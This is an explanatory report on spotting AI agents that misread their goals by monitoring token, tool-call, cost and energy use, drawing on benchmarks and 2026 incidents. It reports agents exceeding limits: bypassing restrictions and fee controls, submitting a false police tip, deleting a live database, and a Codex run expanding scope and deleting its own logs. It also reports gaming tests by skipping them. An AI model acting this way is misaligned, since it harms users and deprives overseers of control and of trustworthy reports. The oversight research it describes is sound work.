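# Detecting Misread Goals in AI Agents from Unusual Resource Use

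## What is a quiet misreading, and what does an agent's resource record show?

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in repeated steps, calling software tools and reading their results, with little or no supervision. People use agents to repair code, search records, write summaries and run computer systems. The request is usually a sentence or two in ordinary language, so the agent has to fill in many details the person left out, and sometimes it gets them wrong. It can then finish a task that nobody wanted and report success.

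Every attempt also uses resources, including text processing, tool calls, time, electricity and money. An unusual pattern of use might reveal a misunderstanding before a person notices it. Engineers have long used energy data in a similar way to find faults in buildings that the occupants do not feel. Nobody appears to have published a test on agents that isolates misread goals and relies on resource signals alone, so the evidence is indirect and comes from measurements of agents, studies of how they fail, and the experience with buildings.

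### How an agent run works

A run is one attempt by an agent at one task, from the request to the final report. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes the steps in its programmers' guide *agent loop*. The program around the model sends it the request, standing instructions, and a list of available tools. The model replies with text, tool requests, or both. The program runs any requested tools and sends the results back to the model. This repeats until the model replies without requesting a tool, and that reply is the final report.

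In the guide's worked example, a user asks for a fix to the failing tests in one file. The agent runs the tests and gets three failures. It opens two files, edits one, and reruns the tests, which now pass. It then writes a sentence announcing the fix, for a total of four model calls and five tool calls. Model calls are easy to count in the command-line version of GitHub's Copilot because each pass through the cycle is exactly one model call, and GitHub's *The agent loop* includes a one-line search of the event log that totals them.

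Each model call uses tokens, which are chunks of text, often a word or part of one. Providers charge by the token, counting both the input tokens the model reads and the output tokens it writes. At every call, the model rereads the whole history, including its own earlier replies and every tool result. Suppose the opening material is 10,000 tokens long and each step adds 2,000. Ten calls then use 190,000 input tokens, and twenty calls use 580,000. Doubling the number of steps roughly triples the input tokens, so a run that goes on too long stands out more in its token count than in its step count.

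Caching and summarizing complicate this arithmetic. Providers cache the repeated part of the text and charge less than the normal rate to read it, but more to store it. When the history nears the model's limit, the program replaces the older part with a summary, which cuts the input count abruptly. Anthropic warns that the summary may leave out specific early instructions. Goal drift, a change of goal during a run that started correctly, could begin this way.

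Tool calls also take time and use the processor of the machine they run on, and some, such as web searches, carry a fee.

### What the record holds, and who can read it

The resource record is the log of what a run consumed. Its parts reach different people at very different speeds.

| Quantity | Who can see it | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| Model calls, tool calls, elapsed time | Whoever operates the agent | As they happen |
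| Input and cached tokens | Whoever operates the agent | After each model call |
| Output tokens, estimated cost | Whoever operates the agent | At the end of the run |
| Token totals for an organisation | Its administrators | Usually within 5 minutes |
| Compute and energy | The owner of the hardware | Up to 10 readings a second |
| Actual charges | Account administrators | From a day to a month |

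Even the fast readings can be incomplete or inaccurate. According to Anthropic's *Track cost and usage*, the output count attached to each step is only a placeholder, and the true figure arrives with the final message. The cost in that message is estimated from a price list on the user's own machine and can differ from the bill. One of the token totals leaves out sub-agents, the helpers that a main agent can start, so it would be misleadingly low for an agent that passed most of a job to them. The cost total includes sub-agents. Cost can also vary between otherwise identical runs, because the cache lapses after five minutes by default for many users and a long pause can therefore make a run more expensive.

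Administrators get broader but less detailed data. Anthropic's *Usage and Cost API* gives them token counts by the minute and costs by the day, grouped by access key, workspace or model, but not by run. If twenty agents share a key, one odd run is hidden in the total. Anthropic also gives some enterprise customers figures for each user, which narrows the search to a person but not to a run.

A monthly bill is less detailed and less timely than a live step counter. *Knowing the differences between Billing and Cost Explorer data*, from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, describes billing data as monthly and without detail on individual resources, while AWS's cost-analysis tool can show hourly data. AWS also has an automatic spending alarm, which needs ten days of history and can take up to 24 hours to react. By default, it sends an alert only when spending exceeds the expected level by more than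 40% and by at least $100. The sample output in Anthropic's guide shows a test-fixing run that cost about three cents. The cost of such a run could grow a thousandfold, to about $30, and still be below the $100 threshold.

Energy is harder to use than it sounds because, on a dedicated machine, it largely reflects how long the agent ran. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does the Energy Go?*, gave an agent 50 software-repair tasks on a server with two graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that run the model) and sampled the processors' energy counters ten times a second. One task took about 2,989 kilojoules, or 0.83 kilowatt-hours. The GPUs drew around 800 watts while the model generated text and about 150 while a tool ran. Energy per turn tended to rise through a run because later turns lasted longer, while average power barely changed.

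On a shared machine, an agent's energy reading also depends on the other work running there. When Luo and colleagues raised the load of ordinary chat requests from one a second to sixteen, energy per token fell from 2,955 to 920 millijoules. An identical agent run could plausibly register a third as much energy at a busy hour as at a quiet one. GPU readings alone missed 41–45% of the server's energy use, and a customer who rents access to a hosted model cannot see even those readings. The review *Towards Energy-Efficient Large Language Model Inference* (2026) describes the energy consumption of agents as largely unexplored.

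### Misreadings and other failures

A misreading is a run in which the agent pursues a goal other than the one the person meant. It isn't always the agent's fault, because the request may express the intended goal badly. Unlike goal drift, a misreading is present from the first step.

Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, distinguish two forms of misreading. In a wrong-target misreading, the agent does the right kind of thing to the wrong object, such as deleting the wrong branch of a code repository. In an over-scope misreading, it does more, or acts more broadly, than the person asked. When instructions were deliberately vague, 55.8–67.8% of the runs in which the agent acted contained one or both. Some misreadings fit neither label. *FAMA* (2026), a study of tool-using agents, describes an agent that processes a return when the customer wanted an exchange, which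 is the wrong operation on the right object.

An agent may understand a request correctly and still make mistakes in carrying it out, such as miscounting the entries in a search result. This is a separate problem from misreading the goal. In *AgentRx*, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) sorted 170 failed runs by root cause. They used one label for an agent that misinterprets the user's goal and plans accordingly, and others for departing from a correct plan, misunderstanding a tool's output and sending a malformed tool call.

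Technical malfunctions matter more for this subject because they too can use a lot of resources. The standard case is a retry loop, in which an agent keeps repeating a failing call even though its goal may be right. Even a single failed call can be hard to diagnose. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) traces the same symptom to an argument that the agent invented, an outside service that is down, or a malformed reply that the agent didn't check. Cost alarms for agents already look for loops. AWS's *Establish proactive anomaly detection for agent cost patterns* suggests an alert when token use reaches five times the session average, or when tool calls reach three times their usual rate, to catch runaway reasoning loops and "tool invocation storms."

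An agent can also knowingly act against instructions. The practical test is whether its plan or reasoning states the instruction correctly while its actions break it. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 23 kinds of failure from Reddit posts, including agents that bypass a security control to get past an obstacle. In one case, a user asked an agent to make failing tests pass, and the agent marked the tests to be skipped. Telling whether that agent misunderstood the request or gamed it requires reading what it wrote while working, because a token count can't distinguish the two.

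A misreading is quiet when no error appears and the result looks plausible. The completion signals built into agent software don't reveal such misreadings. Copilot always emits one signal when the agent's loop stops, and may emit another when the model marks the task as complete, which GitHub says reflects only the agent's own assessment. Neither signal involves checking the result against what the person wanted. Quiet failures can also be serious. Mittal and colleagues surveyed 73 experienced users, and the failures they rated as more severe were also the ones they considered harder to notice.

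Other misreadings are loud, as in the 2026 PocketOS incident that Ji and colleagues recount. An agent working on a staging system (a rehearsal copy of the real one) reportedly deleted the company's live database and its backups, disrupting the car-rental businesses that relied on it.

The research literature uses a similar but broader term, "silent failure". *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories* (Pathak, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) defines this as a failure that departs from the intended behaviour without a clear error signal. The paper's list includes loops and faulty tools as well as agents that stray from the intended path, so a detector can score well on silent failures while catching few misreadings.

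At one extreme, a misreading leaves no trace in an agent's resource record. Suppose a manager asks an agent in November to summarise last quarter's complaints. The agent takes this to mean the calendar quarter, July to September, but the manager meant the company's fiscal quarter, August to October. The agent runs the same search it would have run for the correct quarter, only with different dates. It reads about as many complaints and writes a summary of about the same length, so it uses about the same resources as a correct run.

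Suppose a developer asks an agent to tidy the test data, meaning a few stale records. The agent instead rebuilds the whole test system. It wipes the database, reinstalls the software, loads fresh data and runs every test to check that everything works. The data ends up tidy, and the agent reports that. But the job took a hundred tool calls when ten would have been enough, and a step counter would have shown it.

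### Why consumption is a tempting signal

Reading an agent's work is slow. Annotators in the study by Barke and colleagues needed 20 to 24 minutes on average for each failed run, and 62.5 hours for all 170. Consumption figures take very little effort to collect by comparison, because the software already produces them. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, a draft standard for logging what agents do, lists token counts among its recommended fields and makes message text opt-in, so an organisation can keep the counts without storing anyone's documents or conversations.

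The figures can also be used without judging the work itself. A reviewer can notice that a complaints summary took ten times the usual tokens without knowing what a good summary looks like. Some detectors built on run logs use more than these figures, though. Pathak and colleagues extract 16 features from each log, which cover the sequence of tools and the prompts themselves as well as token, time and step counts. Success with all 16 features would not show that the counts are enough on their own.

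The counts need a baseline, which is what a healthy run normally consumes under the same conditions. AWS advises collecting two to four weeks of data before setting any threshold, because alarms based on too little history go off falsely and people stop trusting them.

### How to score an alarm

In a hypothetical set of 100 runs, 10 are misreadings, and an alarm goes off when consumption strays too far from the baseline.

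| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misread runs | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Healthy runs | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| All runs | 15 | 85 | 100 |

The base rate is the share of all runs that are faulty (10 of 100, or 10%). The detection rate is the share of faulty runs that set off the alarm (6 of 10, or 60%). The false-alarm rate is the share of healthy runs that set it off (9 of 90, or 10%). Precision is the share of alarms that come from faulty runs (6 of 15, or 40%). Most alarms in this table are false, even though the false-alarm rate is only 10%, because healthy runs far outnumber faulty ones. Precision falls further as misreadings become rarer.

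Looping runs do not fit neatly into either row. An operator would want the alarm, but the agent may have understood the request. A study that counts loops as "faulty" will therefore report better figures than one that counts only misread goals.

Detection delay is the time, or the number of steps, between the start of a fault and its discovery. A misreading starts at step 1, so an alarm at step 12 has a delay of 11 steps. Whether that is soon enough depends on what the agent does before the alarm. If the agent that rebuilds the test system wipes the database at step 4, an alarm at step 12 comes too late to save the data, though it still saves some money.

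## How often do agents misread a request, and how long before anyone notices?

Judging a resource alarm requires knowing how often agents misread requests and how long people take to notice without the alarm. There are few good numbers on either. The most controlled evidence on frequency comes from UnderspecBench, a benchmark Ji and colleagues built to see what coding agents do when an instruction leaves something out.

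### Inside UnderspecBench

The benchmark has 69 families of tasks from the daily work of people who run software systems, such as deleting stale branches, rolling back a release or silencing an alert. Each family is based on a real incident, a known vulnerability or a tool's documented behaviour. The tasks that destroy data, for instance, draw on GitLab's deletion of its own production database in 2017. For each family, the researchers wrote one fully explicit instruction by hand and then produced 31 variants by swapping phrases, for a total of 2,208 prompts.

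The phrases vary in three ways. Intent clarity has four levels, from a prompt that states the action outright to one that drops the context and hints that the system is live. Target certainty also has four levels, from an object's full, unique name to a phrase like "the old one" that fits several objects. Blast radius, or how far the damage from a mistake would spread, has two levels: a contained system, or a shared one where the damage reaches other people and nobody can undo it. The files, tools and correct action stay the same throughout, so any change in behaviour comes from the wording.

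Each agent worked in an isolated container with nobody approving its commands. A script then compared the files and services before and after the run, and recorded whether the agent had done the intended action, whether it had touched a wrong object, and whether it had gone further than the task required. A run was a safe success if the agent did the intended action and committed neither violation. The score doesn't depend on the agent's final report, so the method is well suited to detecting misreadings that the agent doesn't report.

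Ji and colleagues tested five configurations. Three paired OpenCode, a program that can run different companies' models, with Claude Haiku 4.5, Codex-5.1-mini or DeepSeek-v4. The other two were Anthropic's Claude Code with Haiku and OpenAI's Codex with Codex-5.1-mini.

The violation rate of 55.8–67.8% covers only the runs in which the agent acted, although the paper's abstract applies it to all runs. Claude Code, for instance, acted in 48.4% of its runs and crossed a boundary in 27.0%, which is 55.8% of the runs in which it acted. Across the five configurations, agents crossed a boundary in 27.0–46.3% of all runs. In most of the remaining runs, the agent either succeeded safely or stopped without acting, sometimes to ask a question.

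The DeepSeek configuration had both the most safe successes (36.8% of runs) and the most violations (46.3%). It acted in 83% of runs and almost never asked. A ranking by completed tasks alone would have put it first despite its violations.

The wording of the target mattered far more than anything else. These are the pooled results at the two ends of each axis, as shares of the runs in which the agent acted:

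| Wording of the prompt | Wrong target | Over-scope | Safe success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target: unique name | 9.6% | 31.4% | 67.9% |
| Target: vaguest | 75.1% | 87.0% | 8.6% |
| Intent: explicit | 31.9% | 47.3% | 50.9% |
| Intent: vaguest | 50.4% | 66.3% | 29.4% |
| Blast radius: contained | 37.3% | 54.9% | 42.4% |
| Blast radius: shared system | 37.6% | 54.3% | 43.0% |

A run can be both wrong-target and over-scope, so the rows add up to more than 100%. The pooled figures also lean towards the DeepSeek configuration.

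At the vaguest target level, several objects fit the description and careful reading can't identify the right one, so the 75.1% there mostly measures how readily agents guess. The flat result for blast radius is more worrying because it means the agents were no more careful when a mistake would have affected a live, shared system.

Ji and colleagues give no separate rate for fully explicit prompts. The nearest figure is in the top row, which covers every prompt that names its target, including those with vague intent. Even for these prompts, the agent crossed a boundary in 32.1% of the runs in which it acted, and most of those violations were over-scope. Some of the over-scope violations may not be misreadings, because the benchmark counts a needlessly broad or destructive command as over-scope even when it hits the right object. An agent that issues such a command may have understood the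 goal but carried it out carelessly. The wrong-target rate of 9.6% is a safer guide to how often agents misread the goal when the request names its object.

How often agents went over scope also depended on the kind of work. They did so in 14.4% of runs on issue tracking and similar office chores, but in 77.2% of runs on infrastructure and monitoring, where a change to a traffic rule or an alert setting often affects more than the thing the person named.

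### Why these figures are not a base rate

UnderspecBench gives every level of vagueness equal weight. Three quarters of its prompts leave the target open to some degree, and only one in 32 is fully explicit. Real requests have some other mix, which largely determines how often agents misread them. Among runs whose prompt named the target, the agents acted in 70.9% and crossed a boundary in about 23%. Among runs at the vaguest target level, they acted in 59.5% and crossed a boundary in about 54%. Two companies could use the same agent and see very different rates because their staff write requests differently.

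The tasks are also unusual because the researchers picked operations that had gone wrong before. A real operator often has an earlier conversation, a ticket or a colleague's habits to go by, but the benchmark supplies none of these. Ji and colleagues warn against treating the rates as a forecast for workplaces where people approve an agent's actions.

Barke and colleagues sorted failed agent runs by root cause. Some of these runs came from τ-bench, a test in which a simulated customer asks an online shop's agent to cancel an order, exchange an item or change an address. The researchers ran 115 of these tasks with GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and 39 failed. They traced six of the failures to a misread goal, about 5% of all 115 runs. In another 13, the agent lacked information it needed from the customer. Including those raises the share to about 17%, although an agent lacking information hasn't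 necessarily misread anything.

The 5% is a share of all runs, including successful ones, but it comes from only six cases, with one model on one set of retail tasks. The rest of the collection contains only failures, so it can show what share of failures come from misread goals but not how often misreadings happen.

| Source of failed runs | Failed runs | Goal misread | Information missing | Tool output misread |
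|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, retail service | 39 | 6 | 13 | 8 |
| Flash, cloud-service incidents | 42 | 0 | 8 | 14 |
| Magentic-One, web and file tasks | 44 | 4 | 0 | 15 |
| Nine task types from earlier studies | 45 | 3 | 0 | 15 |
| Total | 170 | 13 | 21 | 52 |

Misread goals account for 13 of 170 failures, or 7.6%, based on the percentages that Barke and colleagues publish for each source. Agents misread tool output four times as often as they misread the user's goal. The share of failures from misread goals ranges from zero to 15.4% depending on the work. The Flash agents follow a written troubleshooting guide for each incident, which leaves little room to mistake the goal.

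These shares depend heavily on how the researchers defined their categories. Barke and colleagues put unplanned extra actions under failure to follow the instructions or plan, a label that covers 41 of the 170 runs. Some of those would count as over-scope misreadings. A very generous count that included all 41, plus the 21 with missing information, would reach 44% of failures, though many of these are surely ordinary slips. The labels themselves seem fairly reliable. Three people coded 30 runs independently, and their agreement was high (a mean Cohen's kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect).

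The share may also look smaller in practice than in a benchmark. A benchmark is scored against known answers, so a plausible result for the wrong task counts as a failure. In ordinary use, the same run counts as a success unless somebody objects.

Field data would avoid the problem of artificial tasks, but the available figures tend to count things other than misreadings. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a web digest of Anthropic's safety testing, reports that agents got round a restriction in fewer than 0.01% of completions in the company's own monitoring. A completion is the result of one model call, and a run can contain dozens. With 50 completions to a run, 0.01% of completions could mean as many as 0.5% of runs. More importantly, an agent that gets round a restriction may have understood its task. Logs record blocked actions and workarounds, but to count misreadings, somebody has to find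 out what each person meant.

The retail test suggests a base rate of about 5% for misread requests, while the operations benchmark suggests about 23% even when the request names its target. The rate in everyday office work may well be lower than both, since one test used an old model and the other used tasks with a history of going wrong.

### How long failures stay hidden

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) provides a detailed record of how long people take to notice failures in one personal assistant. The assistant runs on a single Mac, where about 40 scheduled jobs collect notes, write digests and send them to the owner over messaging apps. The paper documents 22 incidents from eight weeks of operation in which something had failed while every automated indicator looked healthy. Those indicators included 4,286 software tests and 827 further checks on the system's configuration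 and behaviour.

The failures went unnoticed for 13 hours to 60 days. A person reading the output found about 70% of them, typically because a digest looked shallow or an expected analysis never arrived.

In the 13-hour case, the agent saved notes under a filename that happened to control the software around it. From then on, it answered every message with a code word, which the software removed before delivery, so the user received nothing. In another case, a component failed to find a settings file and ran without its filter for five days. It logged this, but nobody read the entry.

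In the 60-day case, the operating system kept blocking a backup to an external disk. The 60 days overstate how long people took to notice the problem. Somebody evidently knew about it for part of that time, because the investigation went through six wrong explanations over several weeks. Wu nonetheless reports that silent failures generally took ten to a hundred times as long to detect as to repair.

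Most of the 22 incidents were software or operating faults, and few, if any, involved an agent misreading a request. The largest group, with eight incidents, involved steps that nobody had carried out and diagnostic tools that weren't working. Four others are more relevant because the model produced fluent, false text. In one, error messages leaked into a job's source material, and the model turned them into an analysis of a crisis at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In another, which resembles a misreading, the user asked a question about system design and received instructions for dealing with an unrelated alert that had arrived 36 minutes earlier.

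According to Wu's summary, these four went unnoticed for hours to days, less time than the worst technical faults. But in the detailed account, one of the four went unnoticed for weeks. It was a weekly review that contained leftover headings instead of real content, and it looked plausible enough that the people who received it and looked it over casually missed the problem.

All of this comes from one system with one unusually attentive owner. Wu classified the incidents with Claude, which also helped run the system and draft the paper, and no outsider checked the labels. The 70% is a rough share of the failures that somebody eventually found, not a detection rate, because nobody knows how many failures people missed altogether. It also leaves out failures that were still hidden when the study ended, so the longest delays may be longer than 60 days. The collection excluded any failure that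 the software tests caught at once, so the tests were bound to have caught almost none of the incidents in it.

### Delays at Anthropic

Anthropic, a large AI company with its own monitoring, has also been slow to notice unintended actions by its models. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which it published on 9 October 2026, describes four kinds of behaviour by Claude: running commands on a server through a software flaw, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, bypassing a token or fee requirement that protected some data, and using link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal.

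Most of these cases were not misreadings. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic calls the common pattern "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task as given.

Vague wording still contributed to the failures. According to a summary on PyTorchKR, a Korean developers' forum, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), Anthropic thinks some of them might have been prevented by tasks that spelled out the target, the permitted actions and the limits on network access. Anthropic also acknowledges that vague tasks come up every day in real use.

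One incident looks like an over-scope misreading. On 18 July, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, and Claude submitted its form, indicating that it might have information about a case. Anthropic presumably didn't want Claude to send the police a false tip, but a literal reading of the task allowed it, so much of the fault lies in the instruction.

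The police learned of the tip on 7 October, 81 days later, and only because Anthropic told them. Fortune reports that the police then found it in the site's records, labeled as spam, and that the site had never forwarded it to them. *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026) relays a TechCrunch report that Anthropic did not discover the incident until more than two months after the submission.

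An earlier case took even longer to surface. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four occasions on which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. The request itself was wrong about the facts, so these were not misread requests in the usual sense, but they show how long an incident can go unnoticed. In July, Anthropic reported three incidents after searching about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed the fourth, from January, because it overlooked the set of transcripts that contained it. Staff came across that set in August while preparing material for METR, an independent evaluator.

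That incident therefore stayed hidden for at least six months, even though a full transcript existed. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated first pass picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. A resource alarm would play roughly the same role as the first pass, using little compute to select transcripts for closer reading. However, the first pass looked for web addresses, which are much more specific than a high token count.

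### What a monitor has to beat

A spending alarm can be slow and still be useful when nobody is waiting for the work, as with Wu's scheduled jobs and Anthropic's automated tests. The police tip went unnoticed for two months, so even an alarm that took a day to react would be quick by comparison.

The standard is much higher when a person asks for something and reads the answer straight away. A manager who asked for last quarter's complaints might notice the wrong dates within seconds, and an alarm at the end of the run would add nothing. But the manager might also forward the summary without checking the dates, and the error could then last until somebody made a decision based on it. None of these sources measures how often each happens.

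Speed only helps if the resource record looks different when the agent has the wrong goal. Submitting the police form may have taken only one more action than filling it in and stopping. Reading the output doesn't depend on such a difference, and it can take little time. Wu set aside 30 minutes a week to look over what the assistant had sent, and these reviews continued to find more silent failures than the automated checks did.

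## Which misreadings change what an agent consumes?

The agent that submitted the police form and the hypothetical one that rebuilt a test system both went beyond what anybody wanted, but only the rebuild would stand out in a resource record, because it took ninety extra tool calls. How much a misreading changes resource use depends on how much larger or smaller the mistaken task is than the intended one.

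### More, less or about the same

The expected effects below follow from how runs work. Nobody appears to have measured them.

| Misreading | Example | Expected consumption | Main exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-scope | The user wants a few stale records removed, and the agent rebuilds the test system | More | One broad command can do a lot in a single call |
| Goal with no recognisable end point | The user wants a report "as accurate as possible", and the agent never stops checking it | Grows until something stops the run | A low step limit ends the run before the total looks odd |
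| Wrong target | The user wants one quarter's complaints summarised, and the agent summarises another's | About the same | The wrong object is much larger or smaller |
| Too narrow a reading, or early stopping | The user wants a function renamed throughout a project, and the agent renames it in one file | Less | Repeated checks of the small job bring the total back up |

An agent that does more than it was asked usually makes extra model calls, and input tokens grow faster than the number of calls. Under the earlier example's assumptions, a hundred calls use 10.9 million input tokens, about 57 times as many as ten calls, unless the program summarises the history along the way.

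An agent can also go over scope without taking extra steps. Deleting a whole folder takes one command, the same as deleting a single file inside it. Some of the over-scope violations in UnderspecBench may have been broad commands of this kind, which added nothing to the token count, so its high over-scope rates do not measure how many misreadings a resource alarm could catch.

A run normally finishes only when the model judges that the work is done. If an agent misreads a request as a goal with no end point, its consumption keeps growing until the money runs out, a step limit applies or somebody steps in. For example, an agent might take "Make an index of the network" to mean probing every possible address. One block of private internet addresses, fd00::/8, contains 2^120 addresses, and scanning them all at a billion a second would take around 4 × 10^19 years.

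A wrong-target misreading usually doesn't change total resource use, because the agent performs the same steps on a different object. If the wrong quarter had three times as many complaints, the agent would read three times as much text, but that quarter could just as easily have had fewer. The agent that processed a return when the customer wanted an exchange probably used slightly less than an exchange would have, because it didn't have to look up a replacement item.

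Cost alarms like the ones AWS describes would miss an agent that reads a request too narrowly, because they trigger only on high use. A monitor for misreadings must also flag unusually low use. Dollar thresholds are poorly suited to detecting low use, because a run that normally costs three cents can fall at most three cents below normal.

Low resource use can also have an innocent explanation. An agent that stops to ask which branch the user meant is behaving well and has used very little. The agent that marked failing tests to be skipped would also have finished early, whether it misunderstood the request or gamed it.

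### The limit on any detector

There is a mathematical limit on how well any alarm can work from consumption alone. Suppose somebody gives an agent the same request many times and sorts the runs into those with the right reading and those with a wrong one. Each group has its own spread of consumption. The figures here are invented:

| Consumption | Share of correctly read runs | Share of misread runs |
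|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 25% |
| Typical | 80% | 45% |
| High | 10% | 30% |

An alarm flags runs that fall in some of these bands. Adding a band helps only if it contains a larger share of the misread runs than of the correct ones. In this example, the best alarm flags the low and high bands. It catches 55% of the misread runs and wrongly flags 20% of the correct ones, a gap of 35 percentage points.

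Statisticians call the largest gap that any rule can achieve the total variation distance between the two distributions. It runs from 0, when the distributions are identical, to 1, when they do not overlap at all. In symbols, with C(x) and M(x) as the shares of correct and misread runs at consumption level x:

detection rate − false-alarm rate ≤ ½ Σ |M(x) − C(x)|

For the invented figures, the right-hand side is half of 15 + 35 + 20 points, or 35 points. We halve the sum because both columns add up to 100%, so every surplus in one band has a matching shortfall in another and the sum counts each difference twice. No algorithm can beat this limit, including a randomized one.

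In this example, an alarm that reacted only to high use would catch 30% of misread runs, with a false-alarm rate of 10%. The difference between the two rates is 20 points, which is 15 less than the 35 points available.

If the two distributions match, the limit is zero. An alarm that goes off on 30% of the misread runs will also go off on 30% of the correct ones, which is no better than picking runs at random. The complaints summary with the wrong dates is close to this case.

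When consumption in healthy and misread runs follows bell curves with the same spread, the largest possible gap between the detection rate and the false-alarm rate depends only on how many standard deviations separate the two averages. Half a standard deviation allows a gap of 20 percentage points, one allows 38, and two allow 68. To detect 60% of misreadings with false alarms on 10% of healthy runs, as in the earlier scoring example, misreadings would have to shift average consumption by about one and a half standard deviations. A shift that large is harder to achieve because healthy runs already vary a good deal.

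Misreadings that don't change consumption lower the maximum share of all misreadings that a resource-use alarm can catch. Suppose 60% of misreadings are wrong-target ones that don't change consumption, and the other 40% are over-scope ones with a total variation distance of 0.5 from healthy runs. The distance for all misreadings together is then at most 0.2, so an operator who accepts false alarms on 10% of healthy runs could catch at most 30% of misreadings.

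More detailed records can raise the limit on how well a monitor detects misreadings. Two runs may use the same number of tokens but call different tools, so a monitor that counts calls to each tool can tell them apart, while one that sees only the token total cannot. A cost figure calculated from the token counts adds no information. An alarm that has to go off early can do no better than one that waits until the run ends, since it has only part of the record.

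Setting the best detection rule requires knowing how resource use is distributed both in healthy runs and in runs where the agent misread its goal. Few operators have a set of runs they know to be of the second kind. They can estimate the false-alarm rate from healthy runs, but they have to guess the detection rate.

### Four runaway bills

Several cases of heavy consumption by agents made the news in 2026, and the one most likely to involve a misread goal is also the least well documented. According to Cross (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Spends $78,000 Unsupervised, Deletes Logs*, a user asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, on 10 July to check the interface of one product module. The agent created 826 tasks, moved on to back-end infrastructure, login systems, audits, certification and release work, and switched to a more capable model without asking the user to confirm. Cross gives an estimated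 cost of $78,000. The user had set no spending limits or alerts. The story became public on 26 September, but Cross doesn't say who noticed the spending or when.

Cross attributes this to a failure of scope control in a test version of Codex. That is closer to a malfunction than a misreading, although it looks like an over-scope misreading on an enormous scale. The agent also deleted most of its own logs. The surviving local records are about 2,550 conversation threads with metadata but no raw content, so nobody can reconstruct what the agent took its goal to be. To monitor resource use, an operator therefore needs usage records that the agent can't erase.

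One group of 104 tasks in this case logged about 147.9 billion tokens. Even if the whole $78,000 had been spent on that group, the price would have been about 53 cents per million tokens, so most of the total was probably cached text that the model read repeatedly at a discount.

A much better documented case involves DN42, a network that hobbyists run to practise the routing technology behind the internet's backbone. Lan Tian's *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (2026) reproduces the agent's first message, from 9 May. The agent said its user had asked it to join DN42 and get fully connected "in order to create an index of the network". The deadline was the following week, when its AWS access key would expire.

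The agent decided this job needed five large servers, each with 48 virtual processors and a 22.5-gigabit-per-second connection, along with load balancers and other cloud services. InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026) cites community estimates that a server costing $5 a month would have been enough. The operator noticed about a day later, when charges appeared on their credit card, and shut the agent down. The bill was $6,531.30, which AWS later reduced to $1,894.

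The agent seems to have known what it was supposed to index. Planning such a large scan for a hobby network could count as over-scope, or as poor judgement about the means. But the agent also malfunctioned by applying its set-up template repeatedly, which duplicated the servers each time. The operator blamed these repeats for the bill, according to Kelly, who writes for Waxell, a company that sells spending controls for agents. Kelly also cautions that the story is based on Lan Tian's account and the operator's own statements, and that the public record doesn't show whether the operator had set up any alerts.

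The DN42 bill was for rented servers, which an agent can start with a handful of tool calls, so an alarm based on tokens might not have gone off. AWS logs the launch of a server within minutes, as InfoQ points out, while the cost can take a day to reach the billing data. When an agent can rent equipment, its action log gives an earlier warning than the bill and shows what the agent is trying to do.

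The accounting case is a plainer malfunction. Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, relays it from the news site Help Net Security, which took it from a report by Google Cloud and the security firm Mandiant. An unnamed global financial-services company had assigned an agent to reconcile anomalies in its ledger. The agent came across a corrupted null (a marker for a missing value), and the formatting tool it called to handle the record failed. It then repeatedly tried to force a correction, making more than 15,000 expensive calls in under an hour. The calls ran up about $50,000 in charges and disrupted live transactions before somebody, whom Churchill doesn't identify, caught the problem.

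Churchill calls the agent "under-specified" because nobody had told it how far it could go. That is a fair criticism of the instructions, but the agent apparently had the right goal. It was trying to repair the record it was supposed to repair, but had no way to do so. In a log of resource use, such a loop would look much like a misread goal with no end point, and a simple counter would detect either one. This loop made more than four calls a second, so it would have been hard to miss.

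Amazon's case involved far more money and took much longer to surface. The Financial Times first reported it. According to Tom's Hardware, the task was to match author details with Amazon listings using Anthropic's Claude Sonnet model. The bill reached $1.8 million, 860% over budget, which implies a budget of roughly $200,000. *Amazon's AI agents racked up huge bills while executives try to explain* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the overspending went unnoticed for nearly five months.

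Shopifreaks' *Amazon burned $1.8M on a Claude project that ran 860% over budget* (2026) reports that engineers described the overspending at a staff meeting on 28 July. The matching tool never shipped. Two other projects, a financial auditing tool and a logistics system, went over budget by about $541,000 and $134,000. The engineers said that errors that used to be cheap to fix had become "catastrophically expensive" once agents were doing the coding. Amazon called the examples cherry-picked.

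An "error" here could be a misread goal, a loop or simply bad code, so the case can't be classified. It also differs from the other three as evidence because $1.8 million is the total for a project, presumably spread over a great many runs. Each run could have looked ordinary while the total climbed. An alarm that compared single runs with a baseline might have missed the problem, but a monthly comparison with the budget would have caught it. Amazon is now building automatic spending limits, according to TNW's *Amazon spent $1.8m on a Claude job that failed*.

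### Other reasons for heavy use

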